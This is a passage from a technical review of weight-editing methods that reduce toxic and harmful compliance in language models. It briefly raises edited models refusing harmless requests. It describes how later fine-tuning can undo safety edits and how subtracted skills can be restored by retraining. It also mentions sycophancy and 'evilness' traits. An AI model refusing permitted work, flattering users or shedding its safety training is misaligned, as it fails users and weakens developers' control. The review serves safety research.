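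The three human judges were the paper's authors. They saw each pair of answers in random order and agreed 78% of the time on the first 50 comparisons, by a measure that gives partial credit when only one judge calls a tie. They then judged the other 150. Random order hides which model wrote which answer only if the answers look alike, and a refusal next to an insult would reveal which model was edited. Hiring independent judges for 200 comparisons would have cost little.

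### Refusals that nobody trained

When asked to insult someone on the internet, the original Alpaca-LoRA replied, "You must be really stupid if you think that's a good idea." The edited model replied, "Sorry, I can't do that." Zhang and colleagues found this surprising, because their instruction data contained no similar refusals.

The probability formula for subtraction suggests how it could happen. Suppose the original model begins its reply with an apology 3% of the time, which it could have learned from ordinary web text. Toxic training teaches it to answer such requests with abuse, and the apology drops to 0.01%. Subtracting at λ = 0.4 multiplies the original probability by (0.03/0.0001)^0.4, or about 10. After rescaling, the model apologises about 23% of the time. This can work without anyone supplying examples of refusals, as long as the original model occasionally produces them and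 toxic training makes them much rarer.

These refusals make the helpfulness scores harder to interpret, because GPT-4 gave "Sorry, I can't do that" 10 out of 10. Part of the gain on toxic instructions may therefore come from refusals. Refusing to insult a stranger is good, but the same mechanism could make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble toxic ones, and the team didn't count refusals.

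Other printed examples show a milder change or none. Asked for a controversial statement about news reporters and ratings, the original model said that reporters care more about ratings than the truth. The edited model said that reporters had come to rely more and more on ratings to stay competitive, a claim that is barely controversial. Asked if Justin Trudeau is intelligent, both models said that he is not. That answer is unkind, but Detoxify scored it at only 0.023, so the classifier would have missed it too.

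Hu and colleagues, who proposed removing general ability from the toxic adapter before subtracting it, used the same toxic data and test instructions. Their toxic adapter started from a base model, so it also had to learn to answer instructions. On its own, it gave toxic replies to 49% of the 200 instructions, compared with 12.5% for an ordinary adapter trained on Alpaca-GPT4 instruction data. Excluding settings that made the model too repetitive, subtracting the toxic adapter directly worked best at λ = 0.4 for the Alpaca-GPT4 adapter and at 0.2 for another trained on WizardLM data.

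They saw the same weakness when they subtracted an adapter trained on untruthful answers. As λ rose, direct subtraction made the answers less accurate and more repetitive. At its best setting, direct subtraction raised accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 33.3% to only 33.5%, while their own method reached 36.0%. Truthfulness and toxicity are different traits, but the damage to the answers is what one would expect if the adapter had also learned how to answer questions in general.

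### Whether the edit survives further training

Developers often fine-tune an instruction-tuned model again, for customer service, say, or for another language. Hawkins and colleagues tested what this does to toxicity. They trained LoRA adapters on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, for a single pass on one modest graphics processor. The last column gives the toxicity afterwards:

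| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

A little training on harmless data made five of the six models more toxic, and Gemma-2-2B became ten times as toxic as before. For Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models, the training undid most or all of the improvement from instruction tuning. The Phi models can't be compared this way because Microsoft hasn't released their base versions.

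Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training or may pick up patterns from the new data. Forgetting should move each model back toward the toxicity of its base model, while learning from the new data should bring them all to a similar rate. The second explanation seems to fit their results better. Gemma-2B finished well above its base model, which forgetting alone can't explain, and the six models' toxicity rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before training on Dolly but only from 5.8% to 8.8% afterward. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from one dataset and one round of training.

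The toxicity of models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online was just as hard to predict. On severely toxic prompts, a German version of Llama-3.1-8B was less toxic than the original (5.7% versus 7.2%), and a Chinese version was more toxic (10.2%). A customer-support version of Gemma-2B had an overall toxicity rate of 2.4%, more than twice the original's. None of these models came with published safety tests.

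A subtracted toxic vector could be just as fragile. If later training changes the edited weights by δ, the final weights are

θ − λτ + δ

The subtraction is still part of the sum, but this doesn't guarantee anything about the model's behaviour, because the weight change δ can make toxic text more likely in a different way. Gemma's instruction tuning was also still part of the sum after fine-tuning on Dolly.

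No published experiment appears to have subtracted a toxic vector from a language model, trained the result on harmless data and measured toxicity again. The closest test of retraining after subtraction comes from the robot-control experiments, in which Wang and colleagues subtracted the skill of opening a drawer from a model and then trained it on that skill again. After 250 steps it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned the skill failed all 20 after the same training. They conclude that the subtraction had masked the skill rather than erased it, though they tested only one skill in one training run.

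This is a harsher test than Dolly because it retrained the model on the behaviour that the edit had suppressed. It suggests that someone could deliberately restore the toxicity quickly by training on toxic text. It doesn't show whether the toxicity would return if a company fine-tuned an edited model on its own product manuals.

A different kind of weight edit has faced harmless training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with pruned ones, in which selected weights are set to zero. After one pass through Dolly, both versions answered a set of harmful requests, and an automatic grader scored how harmful the answers were:

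| Model | Ordinary, after Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 | −88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 | −59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 | −32% |

So an edit to the weights can at least partly survive harmless training, though the protection was weakest in the largest model. However, because pruning removes weights and subtraction only shifts them slightly, there is no strong reason to expect the two to last equally well.

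*Unlearning*, or training a model to forget chosen material, has a similar problem. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning significantly undermines a standard method for removing hazardous knowledge. The paper adds a penalty during unlearning that makes the removal less sensitive to further training. A developer can't add such a penalty to plain subtraction, because it involves no training once the toxic model has been trained.

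*LoX* (2025) offers a training-free alternative, which is to overshoot. It takes the weight change from a base model to its safety-trained version and adds an extra helping of the strongest directions in that change. Without the restriction to the strongest directions, the formula would be

θ_safe + α(θ_safe − θ_base) = θ_safe − α(θ_base − θ_safe)

The right-hand side is negation with the base model in place of the toxic model. The method keeps only as many directions as it needs to match the safety-trained model's resistance to harmful requests to within one percentage point. Developers who have both the base and safety-trained models do not need to train a toxic model.

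The approach assumes that safety and ordinary ability have separate directions, which *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes. If they share directions, training on ordinary tasks will keep disturbing safety, however far a developer overshoots.

The cautious approach is to subtract the toxic vector after the last round of fine-tuning and measure toxicity again after any later change. A developer who keeps the vector can subtract it from a fine-tuned version of the original model, because each weight in that version still corresponds to a weight in the original.

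### Subtracting harmful behaviour

Later work on instruction-tuned models has mostly moved from toxic language to harmful compliance, which means answering a dangerous request. A model can politely explain how to defraud a pensioner without using toxic language, or use toxic language while safely refusing to explain. Hawkins and colleagues report a toxicity of 0.8% for a version of Gemma-2-2B whose makers had altered it to refuse less, against 0.6% for the original. Showing that a method reduces harmful compliance therefore doesn't show that it reduces toxicity, or the reverse.

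In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of a chat model on harmful questions with harmful answers. They took the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, kept the 10% of entries with the largest changes and set the rest to zero. They then multiplied the result by a λ between 2 and 3 and subtracted it from the original weights. A second stage adds a steering vector to the model's activations while it runs. They computed this vector from about 30 questions, each paired with both a safe and a harmful answer.

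The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-chat answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4:

| Test | Original | Whole vector subtracted | Largest 10% subtracted | Largest 10%, plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.8% | 21.7% | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| DangerousQA | 8.5% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| HarmfulQA | 24.0% | 24.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| HEx-PHI | 42.4% | 39.7% | 24.9% | 11.8% |
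| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 33.3% | 9.6% | 5.7% |

The last row deserves less weight than the others, because the harmful training data came from NicheHazardQA itself.

Subtracting the whole vector worked on GPT-2, but here harmful answers rose slightly on four of the five tests, and on all five with another chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. These increases are small enough to be chance, so plain subtraction appears to have had no effect. Subtracting the trimmed vector reduced harmful answers from both models on every test. On AdvBench, it lowered Mistral's rate of harmful answers from 61.0% to 39.8%, and steering lowered it further to 24.2%.

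Hazra and colleagues describe the discarded entries as redundant, but trimming also makes the edit smaller at any given λ. If the entries followed a bell curve, a vector with only the largest 10% would be about two-thirds as long as the full one. When the team varied the share of entries kept in Llama-2, harmful answers fell from 8.5% to 6.0% at a share of 10%, then rose to 7.5% at 20% and 9.0% at 40%. General knowledge declined as the share grew. This could mean that the small entries do harm, or that λ was too large for the fuller vectors. Subtracting the whole vector at several smaller values of λ would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test.

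The complete method had modest side effects. Llama-2's score on MMLU fell from 46.9% to 45.6%, and its scores on two tests of common sense and science fell by about 1.5 points each. The model also refused 8.7% of harmless questions, down from 17.8%, so it didn't become safer by refusing questions indiscriminately. Mistral's refusal rate on harmless questions barely changed.

Plain subtraction did much better on models that other developers had already fine-tuned for mathematics or programming. These had become far more willing to answer harmful requests:

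| AdvBench | Original | Whole vector subtracted | Largest 10% subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 79.6% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| LlamaMath | 56.7% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2% | 59.8% | 62.1% |

This gives some support to subtracting last, since the edit repaired part of the damage from later training. It also fits poorly with the argument that subtraction works badly on behaviour a model already shows strongly. The explanation may be that the vector came from a chat model that still refused many harmful requests, rather than from these fine-tuned models, so harmful training had plenty to change. If so, developers should make the toxic vector from the best-behaved model in the family, even when they plan to subtract it from a worse one.

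*ProSocialAlign* (2025) uses the same trimmed subtraction as one stage of a larger method, so the recipe has outlived the original paper.

### Protecting the habit of answering

Trimming by size ignores what each entry does. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, instead try to find the layers that carry instruction-following and subtract less from them. Their method needs three models: a base model, its instruction-tuned version, and a version fine-tuned further on the unwanted behaviour. For each layer it compares two weight changes:

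- instruction vector = instruction-tuned weights − base weights
- combined vector = unwanted model's weights − base weights

If the two point in nearly the same direction, the method treats the layer as mainly used for following instructions and reduces that layer's share of the vector to be subtracted. This vector is the unwanted model's weights minus the instruction-tuned weights.

The reduction follows one of three rules. The first two rank the L layers from most to least similar. The layer with rank r gets a weight of r/L under the first rule and log r / log L under the second. In a model with 32 layers, the layer ranked 16th would get a weight of 0.5 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second. The third rule gives a weight of 0 to every layer whose cosine similarity reaches a threshold and a weight of 1 to the others.

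The similarity measure has a weakness. The combined vector is just the instruction vector plus the unwanted change, so the two will look alike in any layer where the unwanted change is small, whatever that change does. Suppose it is perpendicular to the instruction vector and r times as long. The cosine similarity is then

1 / √(1 + r²)

which stays above 0.95 until r reaches about 0.33. At a threshold of 0.95, a perpendicular change survives only if it is at least a third as long as the change from instruction tuning. So the rule is partly another filter for size, like the one in Safety Arithmetic, although it works on whole layers and also drops changes that run parallel to instruction tuning.

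Chen and colleagues tested subtraction with a publicly shared "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, so they did not have to train a harmful model themselves. They subtracted the resulting vector from five models related to Llama-3 and tuned for Traditional Chinese, German, Japanese, Russian and Thai, using the threshold of 0.95 and λ = 1. Only about 10% of the layer vectors remained after the threshold was applied. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 330 translated harmful questions from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

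They report that the method beat plain subtraction and Safety Arithmetic while keeping scores on language tests close to the original. They also say that harm scores fell below 2 in every language, but the one result they spell out is a fall from 3.60 to 2.57 in German, which is still above 2. They used a λ of 0.8 for plain subtraction, so some of the method's advantage over it may come from the amount subtracted. A vector made from English-language models reduced harmful answers in other languages, which is the more useful finding. It is unknown whether a toxic vector would transfer as well, and insults depend much more on the particular language than fraud does.

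The harmful model's training offers another way to protect ordinary ability. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method called SKU, which trains the harmful model on three goals at once:

loss = w₁ · L_harm + w₂ · L_random + w₃ · L_retain

The first term trains the model to give harmful answers to harmful questions. The second trains it on harmful answers taken at random from other questions, so that it learns harmfulness in general and not just particular question-answer pairs. The third preserves performance on ordinary material. If the harmful model stays good at ordinary tasks, its weight change affects them less, and subtracting that change should do less damage. The version in this paper used 40,000 harmful examples and subtracted the whole vector at λ = 1.

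Contrastive weight steering, which *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* introduced in 2025, removes the shared part by subtraction. It trains two LoRA adapters on answers to the same kind of simple question, one showing a trait and the other its opposite. To get the answers, the researchers told the model in a hidden instruction how to behave, then left that instruction out of the training data. Let s be what both rounds of training teach, such as the format and length of the answers, and let b be the trait. The difference between the two weight changes is

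(s + b) − (s − b) = 2b

For toxicity, a developer would train one copy on toxic replies and another on civil replies to the same instructions. The edited weights would be θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ_civil). Since both copies learn to answer instructions, the weight change they share, s, should mostly cancel. Part of s remains if the copies are poorly matched, for example because one trains for longer or the toxic replies tend to be shorter. Because of the factor of 2, a λ suited to an ordinary toxic vector would also be too strong here.

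Gao and colleagues relied on a similar cancellation in *Ethos*, where adding a non-toxic vector preserved the fluency of OPT-1.3B. OPT-1.3B is a base model, but this result is the best available evidence that the cancellation would help with toxic text.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* tests other traits. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, weight steering changed the substance of answers, while steering the activations often changed only the tone. For a trait the researchers call "evilness", weight steering generalised better than activation steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. The researchers then trained a model never to refuse school mathematics questions. Applying a refusal vector made it decline harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, although mixing refusals into the original training also generalised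 surprisingly far. They checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so the effect on general ability is still unclear.

The same vectors can help monitor later training. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between an "evil" vector and the weight change from a new round of fine-tuning. With a few exceptions, higher similarity identified the datasets that made a model misbehave more broadly, even without a prompt that exposed the problem. A developer could compare each later fine-tune with the toxic vector and rerun the toxicity tests immediately if the similarity was high. The tests would still be needed if it was low, since fine-tuning on Dolly made Gemma more toxic even though Dolly contains no deliberately toxic text.
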